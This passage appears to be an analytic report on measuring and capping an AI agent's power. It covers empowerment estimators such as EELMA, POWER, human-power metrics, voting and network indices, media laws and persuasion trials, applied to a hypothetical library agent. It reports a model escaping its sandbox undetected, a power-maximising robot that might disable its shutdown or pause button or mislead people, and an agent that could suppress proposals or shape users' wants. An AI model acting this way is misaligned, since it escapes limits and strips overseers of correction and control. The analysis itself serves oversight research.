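Empowerment grows more slowly than the number of action sequences because many sequences end on the same cell. Moving north and then south, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. Walls reduce empowerment further. From a corner, the agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps, which gives it 2.58 bits of empowerment, and an agent walled in on all sides has 0 bits.

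The original definition of empowerment is unsuitable for an operator, partly because it counts only what the agent can perceive. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. An operator also cares about damage the agent never notices, and should therefore measure changes in the world itself.

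The original definition also assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes a later version by Capdepuy in which the agent can respond to what it observes along the way. Salge and colleagues expected the change to make little difference in most settings, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that reads each reply before writing its next email, so a worst-case measure has to allow for it.

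### Estimating empowerment from an agent's text

Nobody can count all the states that an agent on the open web could reach. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) use a method called EELMA to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment, from records of an agent's runs. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the action an agent actually takes and a later state, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. It omits the step in standard empowerment that maximizes this information over the ways the agent could choose its actions.

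The researchers first run the agent hundreds of times. They divide the records into triples of an observation, the action that followed, and the observation a random number of steps later. Different texts can describe the same state, for example "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", and a program that counted exact wordings would treat them as two. EELMA therefore uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network then condenses each embedding to 32 numbers.

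The researchers next train networks to pick out the true later observation from a batch of 256, first from the earlier observation alone and then from that observation and the action together. If the action makes the true one much easier to pick out, the agent's choices are steering events. After successful training, the difference between the two scores approximates

log₂ [P(later state | present state and action) / P(later state | present state)].

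Suppose an agent on a login page later reaches the site's control panel in 20 per cent of all runs, but in 80 per cent of the runs where it types the right password. A run where it does both contributes log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. EELMA's estimate is the average of these contributions over all the triples.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both are simple enough that the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values, where 1 means both put the situations in the same order.

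A high rank correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. When a language model reworded the descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi, the average estimate was 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the directly calculated 0.295. The paper gives a typical error of 0.127 bits for these reworded descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.27 between the averages. The estimate for the grid was much closer, at 0.155 bits against a direct value of 0.134.

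### Results on websites and with software tools

Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modelled on real ones. On three of the four sites, estimated empowerment correlated strongly with the models' scores, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relation, perhaps because its tasks depended on reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

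These scores are higher when an agent succeeds faster. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and its GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but o3's estimated score was lower, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. For a safety cap, an agent that reaches the same result more slowly is almost as concerning.

Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the sandbox in 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, usually for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this artificially inflated its empowerment. An operator might reasonably see the increase as a real gain in what the agent could affect. But the estimate was only about as high as those for o3 and GPT-4o-mini, so an operator watching for unusually high readings would probably have missed the escape.

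On τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, EELMA's estimates for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, rising with performance. On retail tasks the order was reversed. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and EELMA counted the variety of error messages as control.

The most promising result for safety came from a test in which Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. EELMA can therefore detect the importance of a password only a few bytes long, which a count of bytes cannot do. Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to flag influential actions.

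### Why these estimates can't support a cap

True mutual information is never negative, so the reading of −0.094 bits must be too low. An alarm can still be useful with some readings like this if it catches most important actions, but a cap needs an upper bound, which EELMA doesn't provide.

One reason is that effective empowerment depends on what the agent actually does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the influence in actual behaviour can never exceed empowerment, but it can be far lower. If an agent deletes the user database at the first step of every run, its action never varies, so learning the action gives no new information about what follows, and its effective empowerment at that step is 0. In the grid experiments, removing the instruction to reason step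 by step cut the estimate from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the agent could still make the same moves.

The training method also gives no upper bound. Each of the two training objectives is a lower bound on a mutual information, and with batches of 256 neither can exceed log₂ 256 = 8 bits, however much control the agent has. The final estimate subtracts one set of scores from another, and errors in the two sets may not cancel, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

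EELMA also needs many runs, and a 30-day deployment provides only one. If the agent never tried a dangerous action, the records contain nothing about it.

An upper bound that holds in any environment is the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of possible actions. The last column of the grid table shows how loose this bound can be. It is useless for text because it only counts how much the agent can send, so it has the same weakness as a bandwidth limit. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, a 1,000-token email could carry up to 16,600 bits, or about 2 kilobytes, which is more than enough for a signing key.

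An operator can do better if they know the probability of every result of every action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated capacity almost exactly for 50 random states in each of 1,000 simulated environments, with eight actions and five outcomes in every state. This might also be possible for a program with a few permitted commands and no network connection. But nobody knows the probabilities of the different ways people might respond to the library agent's emails.

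### Light switches and floodgates

Even an exact empowerment value wouldn't measure how much harm an agent could do. An agent that can turn a light on or off has 1 bit of empowerment, and so does one that can open or close a floodgate above a town. A longer time horizon doesn't distinguish them, because one choice between two actions can never carry more than 1 bit, however far its consequences spread.

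Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which an assistant can offer a person either a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or real help with any of four goals. Over three steps, the board gives the person 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment and the help gives 3.70 bits, even though the person can't achieve any of the goals with the board.

Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a proxy for being prepared, not as a measure of harm, so it is fair that it leaves out the stakes. An operator still has to get that information from somewhere else.

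One option is to score outcomes instead of counting them, as Turner, Smith and colleagues do in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their measure, POWER, averages the best value the agent could attain under each of many reward functions, which assign scores to outcomes. For example, suppose an agent can choose among k outcomes, and each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1. The average best score is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one outcome, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. Going from 8 outcomes to 16 adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.89 to 0.94.

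POWER can account for stakes. If the reward functions give much larger scores, good and bad, to the floodgate than to the light, controlling the floodgate counts for more. But somebody has to choose those reward functions, and that choice largely determines the result. Calculating POWER also requires finding the best plan for each reward function, which requires a model of everything the agent can affect.

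### Measuring what people can still achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn the question round and measure how much people can still achieve with the agent present. They revise the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. (The later version gives less credit for goals that take longer.) With the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, the person's power is

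log₂ [C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + … + C(gₙ)²].

Suppose a volunteer can reliably publish a release, undo a change, answer a user and withdraw the agent's access. With these four options, the volunteer's power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent changes some settings so that each attempt works only half the time, each option counts as 0.5² = 0.25, and the volunteer's power falls to log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

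Heitzig and Potham combine these figures across people in a way that protects those with the least power. With their 2025 settings, no gain for someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to increase this total without knowing anyone's actual goal. In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, a robot trained only to increase the person's power fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. A grid with one robot and one person is weak evidence about how agents would behave among real people, and Heitzig and Potham say that such tests are crucially needed.

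They also concede several side effects:

- The robot might gain more power than it gives people, for example by doing research that only it can understand.
- It might mislead people about how others will behave, if the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals.
- It would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable its pause button too.
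- It might shift power from some people to others, or from one time to another.

Heitzig and Potham argue that these effects may not be bad, because they occur only when they increase total human power according to the metric. Their argument depends on the metric being right. If the designers have made a mistake, people may need the buttons that the robot has disabled.

These incentives arise when an agent tries to maximise the metric, so an operator could avoid them by using it only for measurement. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the metric as a constraint, such as requiring that human power not fall below its starting level, but they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. Such a constraint wouldn't limit the agent's own power, which could grow while people's stayed the same.

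Measuring people's power does make one part of the problem easier. To guarantee that people keep a certain amount of control, an operator needs a lower bound on it, and records of what happened can supply one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on people's empowerment from two figures: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals an average run satisfies. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, people succeed 90 per cent of the time, and each run satisfies one goal on average. A random goal would be satisfied 25 per cent of the time, and the bound is

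0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.75) ≈ 1.37 bits,

out of a possible 2. The operator also has to check that people succeed more often than chance. If they never got what they wanted but always got one of the other three things, the formula would still give 0.42 bits.

This bound depends on correctly recording what each person was trying to do. It also depends on the set of possible goals, so the operator has to list goals instead of resources. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

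### How the description of the world changes the answer

Measures of control also depend on how the operator describes the world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a time horizon and a chosen level of detail. If the volunteers record the exact text of the agent's 1,000-token email, the agent's empowerment could be as high as 16,600 bits. If they record only whether the recipient donates, it is at most 1 bit. They could therefore meet almost any cap on empowerment by recording less detail, without making anyone safer.

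The horizon matters just as much. On the open grid, the same agent has 2.32 bits of control with a one-step horizon and 7.79 with a ten-step horizon. A longer horizon can also lower the figure. If a lamp switches itself off after a minute, an agent's control of it is 1 bit when measured after 30 seconds and 0 bits when measured after an hour.

A reasonable reply is to fix the description and the horizon at the start and measure only changes. The login experiment did this by comparing actions within one setting. An operator can also choose which parts of the world to count control over, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does with a "sensor". This is good enough for an alarm but not for a guarantee, because the selected parts are a new list, and harm to anything left off it won't register.

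People are the hardest part of an agent's environment to model. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the formula for one agent doesn't extend directly to several that interact, and Song and colleagues accept that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence on others' beliefs, decisions and actions. In principle, we could treat a person as part of the environment and assign a probability to each reaction to each message. But empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent could write, including messages nobody has ever received, so no record of past reactions can establish it.

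Heitzig and Potham reply that general statistics about human goals would mostly be enough for their approach, so it doesn't require knowledge of any individual's goals. That makes the model easier to build, but it still has to predict what people with a given goal will do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that results for modelled people apply to real ones only as far as the model is accurate.

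The library agent's list has no cap in bits. Before the 30 days begin, the volunteers can run the agent many times in a closed copy of the project, look for actions that sharply raise its estimated control, and add to the list whatever those actions unlock. They also write down three things they must always be able to do without the agent's help: undo any change, publish a release, and withdraw the agent's access. They test all three every week.

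## Borrowing measures of power from the social sciences

Empowerment is hard to calculate for the library agent because nobody can predict how people will react to everything it might write. Political scientists have the same problem when they study presidents and senators. Since the 1950s, they, along with sociologists and economists, have proposed several ways to measure one person's power over others. To base a cap on any of these measures, the volunteers would need to know what it counts and whether they could get the data while the agent runs.

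### How much an act changes what people do

Suppose someone stands on a street corner and orders every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but nobody would say that this person has power over them. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, used the example in 1957 to argue that power lies in getting people to do what they wouldn't have done otherwise. He measured it as

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that a person does x if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that the person does x if A doesn't.

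In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is the difference, 0.3. In another, a student has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 0.99 chance if his professor threatens to fail him, so the professor's M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn makes his son go swimming instead of staying at home. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that people who expect such a reaction can exploit it by asking for the opposite of what they want. An operator who caps M should therefore cap its absolute value.

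The volunteers want to limit change that wouldn't have happened without the agent, and Dahl's formula fits that aim. But M can be small even when the agent changes what many people do. Suppose the agent emails 1,000 users about a new release and 300 install it, while 100 of 1,000 similar users install it without an email. M is 0.2. If the 100 or so recipients who would have installed it anyway still do, the email changed what 200 people did. If the email put all of them off, 300 other people must have installed the release because of it, so it changed what 400 people did. With 500 installations in each group, M would be 0, but the email could have changed what all 1,000 recipients did, or none of them.

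The volunteers also have to find p₂, which the agent's logs don't contain. Dahl and two colleagues had a similar problem when they ranked 34 US senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. No record showed who had worked for or against each bill, so they used the senators' votes. Dahl saw that this method would give the highest rank to a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. Likewise, if the volunteers accept nearly all of the agent's recommendations, either the agent is running the project or it has learned to recommend what they already want. Persuasion trials, which compare people who received a message with similar people who didn't, can estimate M for a group, but only for messages that somebody has already tried.

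Dahl also found no way to combine the size of M with the number of people affected and the kinds of thing they do. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to attend a Friday exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding how to compare the two cases. For the same reason, a limit of 0.1 on M means little until the volunteers specify which people and which response it covers. They could name a few responses that matter most, such as a volunteer handing over a password, but they still couldn't measure M before the volunteer had handed it over.

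### What it costs to act and to refuse

Two agents can get the same M in very different ways. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure based only on changes in behaviour leaves out two costs, what A gives up to gain or use the power and what B would lose by refusing. He called the second cost the strength of A's power.

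For example, suppose the library agent raises the chance that a volunteer approves a release without reading it from 0.1 to 0.8, so M is 0.7. The agent might have done this by spending 50 dollars on an outside review that reassured the volunteer, or by writing a two-line email. Refusing might have no consequences for the volunteer, or it might mean a weekend of work if the release repairs a fault that attackers are already using and nobody else knows how to repair it.

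The cost to the agent is interesting because the volunteers already meter tokens and dollars. If getting one person to do one thing always cost at least 5 dollars, an agent with 500 dollars could obtain at most 100 such responses. A cap on money would then also cap influence. Unfortunately, language models have made the minimum price very low. At half a cent per email, 500 dollars could obtain up to 100,000 responses, so the existing counter on email recipients is a much tighter limit.

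The loss from refusing the agent is harder to turn into a cap, but the volunteers can ask in advance what they would lose. If saying no means missing the security fix, the agent has a good deal of power before it sends anything. The volunteers also have power over the agent, since they can withdraw its access. Harsanyi developed a separate measure, based on game theory, for situations in which both sides can apply pressure.

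### Votes and the power they carry

Power is much easier to calculate for decisions that follow written rules. Suppose shareholders A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because each of them can pass a motion with A's help but not without it.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published an index in 1954 that captures this. Imagine the voters joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the voter whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes is pivotal. With n voters there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and

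a voter's power = orders in which that voter is pivotal / n!.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their power is 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

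The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a different count in 1965, which ignores the order in which voters join. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A's departure would defeat any of them, while B's would defeat only the coalition of A and B, and C's only that of A and C. That makes five critical memberships, which gives A 3/5 of the power and B and C 1/5 each. Riker suggested a third count, which is equivalent to crediting everyone who has joined by the time a coalition wins. It gives A 3/7 and B and C 2/7 each. A's share differs across the three methods, but under all of them the voter with 49 votes has the same power as the voter with one.

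Banzhaf had in mind the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. In 1964, its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion, and the other three, including the supervisor with 21 votes, had no power because their votes could never change the result. New York's highest court later required counties that used weighted votes to support their plans with calculations of this kind.

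These indices need only the voting rules, so the volunteers can calculate them before the agent starts. Suppose two volunteers and the agent can each approve a release, and a release needs two approvals. By either index, each has a third of the power. If one volunteer leaves and the rule stays the same, the agent's share rises to a half and it can veto any release. A cap on the agent's index would detect this change, but a cap on its approvals would not, because it still has one.

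The voting indices treat every order or coalition as equally likely, so they don't account for a volunteer who always sides with the agent. Their scores also add up to 1, however much is at stake. Riker illustrates this with three people who have equal chances to determine an outcome and no influence over one another. Shapley and Shubik's index gives each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's measure gives them all zero. An agent without a vote scores zero on the voting indices, even if it writes the briefing that persuades every voter.

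### Position in a network and dependence

Much of the agent's influence will come from talking to people rather than from voting. Sociologists represent contacts between people as a network and measure how central each person is. A person's degree centrality is the number of people they are in direct contact with. Betweenness centrality is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through that person.

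Suppose two groups of five programmers use the library. Within each group, everyone talks to everyone else, but the groups are in contact only through the agent, which knows one person in each. With two contacts, the agent has the lowest degree in the network. It also has the highest betweenness, since all 25 pairs of people from different groups are connected only through it. If the agent misreports what one group wants, the other has no easy way to find out. A cap on the number of contacts would not catch this agent, because by that measure it is the least influential member of the network.

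The volunteers can map the part of the network that runs through the agent's own accounts, because the harness records every message. They can't see private conversations among users, which would show whether the agent is the only link between them. Leaving out those links makes the agent look more central than it is, so a cap based on the map errs on the side of caution. But if the agent starts a mailing list on an unmetered server, it could be more central than it appears on the map.

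The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B cares more about something A can provide, and less when B can get it elsewhere. Emerson, Karen Cook and colleagues later ran experiments in which people at different positions in a network bargained over points. People whose partners had nobody else to deal with did better than those in the middle of the network, so being central doesn't always bring power.

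This helps explain how the agent could gain power without acquiring anything. On day 1, two volunteers know how to publish a release. By day 25, neither has done it for weeks, and the instructions are out of date. The agent has the same permissions as before, but the volunteers now depend on it. Dependence has no natural unit, but time is a workable proxy. The volunteers could switch the agent off for a day and record how long each job takes without it. A limit of, say, four hours to publish a release by hand would cap that kind of dependence, and their weekly test of publishing without the agent nearly checks this already. Users' dependence is harder to test, because the volunteers would have to withhold help from people who need it.

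### Whether power has a common unit

All these figures would be easier to use if the volunteers could convert them into one currency. In *The Concept of Influence* (1963), the sociologist Talcott Parsons described influence as a generalised medium of persuasion, analogous to money, and he compared political power to money in a similar way. If he were right, the volunteers could give the agent an allowance of influence and deduct whatever it spent.

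Chazel (1964) objected to the comparison in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, arguing that power is a hierarchical relation between people, not an instrument like money. In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin made the more damaging objection that money can serve as a medium of exchange only because it is also an agreed measure of value. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good has 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. Money replaces these with a single price, but politics has no equivalent measure.

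Baldwin observes that political resources such as soldiers, tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs and dollars. The difficulty is that people don't agree on how many votes a tank is worth. An operator could choose such exchange rates, as the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in effect does, but the total still wouldn't measure what the agent can get people to do.

In *Who wants Power*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) measured how much people want power, rather than how much they have. They asked people in six countries to divide money between two strangers. They looked for two divisions that each person found equally good, then offered the person a chance to pay to choose between them instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Of the 1,514 people for whom they found such a pair, about 41 per cent would pay to choose, 40 per cent would pay nothing, and 19 per cent would pay to avoid choosing.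 A price for power would therefore settle little, since the same small power had a positive price for some people and a negative one for others.

Baldwin also objects that power doesn't carry over well from one issue to another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but Baldwin noted in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a country can't easily exchange its ability to deter a nuclear attack for leadership of the Third World. A resource can even become a liability, since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear weapons would lose. Baldwin concludes that we can't tell whether something is a power resource until we know who is trying to get whom to do what.

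That counts against a single cap on influence, but it also suggests a way to limit the agent. Baldwin thinks constitutional governments may be safer because authority such as a police officer's is of little use outside a narrow set of situations. The volunteers can similarly keep the agent from converting one resource into another. If every release has to pass the same review whoever wrote it, a good reputation on the forum doesn't help the agent publish code. This approach has limits, because Baldwin expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to be among the most widely useful resources. The library agent has the first three from the start and can build up much of the fourth.

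### Power that leaves no conflict to measure

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that political scientists who studied only decisions were missing half of the subject. Powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up, so that public debate covers only questions that are safe for them. Suppose the library agent sorts incoming messages and prepares the volunteers' weekly agenda. If the agent leaves out a user's proposal to replace it, nobody votes on the proposal, so a voting index can't measure the influence the agent had.

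Dahl's formula can cover this case in principle, if x is "the proposal reaches the agenda" and we compare its probability with and without the agent. But somebody has to know that the proposal existed. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz's approach didn't help with empirical research and failed to separate issues that somebody covertly suppresses from issues that a community's habits keep off the agenda.

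The volunteers are better placed than a researcher studying a town, because every message to the agent passes through a mail server they control. They can keep a copy of all incoming messages and read a random sample. If the agent suppresses 5 per cent of the proposals, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one suppressed proposal (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Sampling would probably catch an agent that regularly suppresses proposals, but it would probably miss an agent that suppresses only a single important one.

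Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective way to exercise power may be to shape what people want, so that they never object. The agent might praise automatic updates in every reply for three weeks, until the library's users want them. If it then proposed to switch them on, everybody would agree, and a record of disputes would contain no case of the agent overriding anyone.

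To measure this, the volunteers would need to know what the users would have wanted without the agent. Lukes's critics have long doubted that an outsider can know this, and the doubt is fair in a community of adults, who can change their own minds for good reasons. A survey taken before day 1 would at least record what people wanted then. If opinions had changed by day 30, the volunteers would still have to work out how much of the change the agent caused, and whether it had informed people or manipulated them.

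### Laws that cap influence by counting something else

Legislators have had to limit influence without a theory of it. German law, for example, forbids private broadcasters to acquire "dominant power over opinion". Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state must prevent any one group from controlling public debate through broadcasting. At first the German states limited how many channels a company could own and how large its stake in each could be. In 1997 they began to count viewers instead. If a company's channels average 30 per cent of all television viewing over a year, the law presumes that it has dominant power. The company cannot then start or buy another channel until it reduces its influence, for instance by selling a channel or giving airtime to independent producers.

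Audience share is a good meter in several respects. Its unit is clear, the shares of a company's channels can be added together, and it is measured continuously by a research organisation that no single broadcaster controls. The 30 per cent figure has a weaker basis. The court had set no number, and the states' governments negotiated one that neither of the two large private television groups had reached. No study showed that power over opinion becomes dangerous at 30 per cent rather than at 20 or 40.

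The law also tries to cover influence outside television. A company with 25 per cent of viewing can count as dominant if its position in related markets, such as newspapers, makes up the difference. When the newspaper publisher Axel Springer tried to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22 per cent of viewing, the commission that enforces the rule had to decide how much weight to give newspapers relative to television. It chose two thirds for daily papers. After including magazines and websites, it arrived at the equivalent of about 42 per cent of viewing and blocked the purchase in January 2006. Springer gave up, but the courts later found the decision unlawful, and the highest administrative court confirmed this in 2014.

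The commission had run into the problem Baldwin described, because nobody had agreed on how to weigh newspapers against television. Much of the audience was also moving to the internet. A company that reaches people only through a video platform or a search engine has no television audience, so the 30 per cent test can't apply to it, however many people rely on it for news. The commission has repeatedly called for a rule that covers all media, but the states kept the television threshold when they rewrote the treaty in 2020.

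Campaign spending limits count money instead of attention. Since 1883 Britain has limited what parliamentary candidates may spend, originally to stop rich men from buying seats. In 2000 it added a national limit for parties, set at 30,000 pounds for each constituency they contest. The government raised this to 54,010 pounds in 2023 to account for inflation, so a party that contests every seat in Great Britain may spend about 34 million pounds. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates in 1976 but struck down limits on spending, reasoning that spending limits restrict speech.

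Spending is easier to audit than opinion, but a spending limit works only if each payment is attributed to the right campaign. In the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the campaign group Vote Leave could spend up to £7 million. Two years after the vote, the Electoral Commission found that Vote Leave had exceeded this limit by almost £500,000. It had worked jointly with a smaller group, BeLeave, whose payments to an online advertising firm should have counted towards Vote Leave's total.

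Money is also a loose proxy for votes. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt compared American congressional candidates who had run against each other more than once, and found that spending had very little effect on the result. A video that supporters share for free can reach millions of people while adding almost nothing to a party's recorded spending. A spending limit can therefore make a contest fairer between parties that campaign in similar ways, but it doesn't limit how many minds a campaign can change.

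The library agent's list caps several things that carry influence, but not influence itself. The agent has no vote on releases or on the project's rules. It may write at most a third of the forum's posts in any week and spend at most $50 of its $500 on promotion. Spending by any other agent working with it counts towards that limit. Copies of all incoming messages go to an archive that the agent can't change, and a volunteer reads a random sample each week.

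## Measuring how far an agent changes beliefs and actions

The caps on posts and promotion limit how much the agent writes, but not how much effect its writing has. Researchers have measured such effects in experiments for about a century. *Persuasion*, a survey of this research by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), describes an early case from the 1920s. Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and gave 2,700 others nothing. In the first group, 42 per cent registered, compared with 33 per cent in the second. The card therefore raised registration by 9 percentage points, which is Dahl's M averaged over a group of people.

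If the volunteers could run such an experiment while the agent works, they might have a meter for influence.

### How a persuasion trial works

Recent trials use conversations instead of cards. Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment group, which talks with a persuader (a person or an AI model), or a control group, which talks about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

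Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 60 in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, which talks about something else. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between these changes, 8 points. Subtracting the control group's change accounts for the drift that can occur when people answer the same question twice. Random assignment matters because people who would choose to talk with a persuader may differ from people who wouldn't.

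An average doesn't show how a change in belief is spread across people. A rise of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that 8 people in 100 went from complete opposition to complete support. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) therefore records both whether a person changes sides and how far the strength of their belief moves towards or away from the AI's position. In the experiment, 304 people gave their view with a slider that couldn't rest at the midpoint, read an AI-generated answer, and set the slider again. Answers in a very confident tone shifted the strength of people's beliefs but were less effective at making them change sides. An operator who wants to know how many people an agent has won over needs to count those who changed sides.

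### The persuasion rate

Trials are hard to compare because they differ in how many people notice the message and in how many would have done what it asks anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjust for both with the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive the message and wouldn't have acted without it.

Let y_T and y_C be the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, e_T and e_C the shares that receive the message, and y₀ the share that would act if there were no message. If the message persuades a fraction f of the people who receive it and wouldn't otherwise act, then

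y_T = y₀ + e_T × f × (1 − y₀),

and the same holds for the control group. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀).

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. The library has 2,000 users, and the agent emails a random 1,000 of them to suggest switching on automatic updates. Of these, 60 per cent open the email, and nobody in the other half sees it. A week later, 32 per cent of the first half have switched updates on, compared with 20 per cent of the second half. The persuasion rate is

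f = 0.12 / 0.6 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 600 who opened the email, 480 would not otherwise have switched updates on. A quarter of those 480 is 120 people, or 12 per cent of the 1,000.

The email therefore had an effect of 12 points and a persuasion rate of 25 per cent. To cap the agent's total influence, the volunteers need the 12-point effect, which measures how many people changed their behaviour. The persuasion rate helps them predict what would happen if more people read the next email. If all 1,000 had opened this one, the rate implies that 200 would have changed their minds.

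A small difference in outcomes can hide a high persuasion rate. In New Haven in 1998, door-to-door canvassers raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 per cent. They reached only 27 per cent of the households on their list, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6 per cent. The rate for mailed cards with the same message was 1 per cent.

The rate is only as accurate as the figure for how many people received the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, gives a rate of 0.94 per cent if the rhetoric could have reached everyone and about 9.45 per cent if it reached a tenth of them. The volunteers have a more reliable figure because their mail server records every recipient, though it doesn't record who reads the message.

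*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) argues that, in general, the usual formula doesn't give the true rate of persuasion for any group of people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's derivation assumes that people receive the message at random and that the persuasion rate, f, is the same for everyone. Neither assumption is likely to hold for the agent's emails, since the users who open them are probably the ones who already trust the agent.

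### Trials of AI against skilled human persuaders

In early 2025, AI models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had some participants talk with a chatbot and others watch a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower university fees charged to a state's residents. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human, so requiring agents to disclose that they are AIs may not make them much less persuasive.

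*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had money at stake. Its four studies, run from October 2025 to May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant exchanged text messages about one of ten UK policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether the other party was human. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by giving information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

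| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Work for a UK fundraising firm; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
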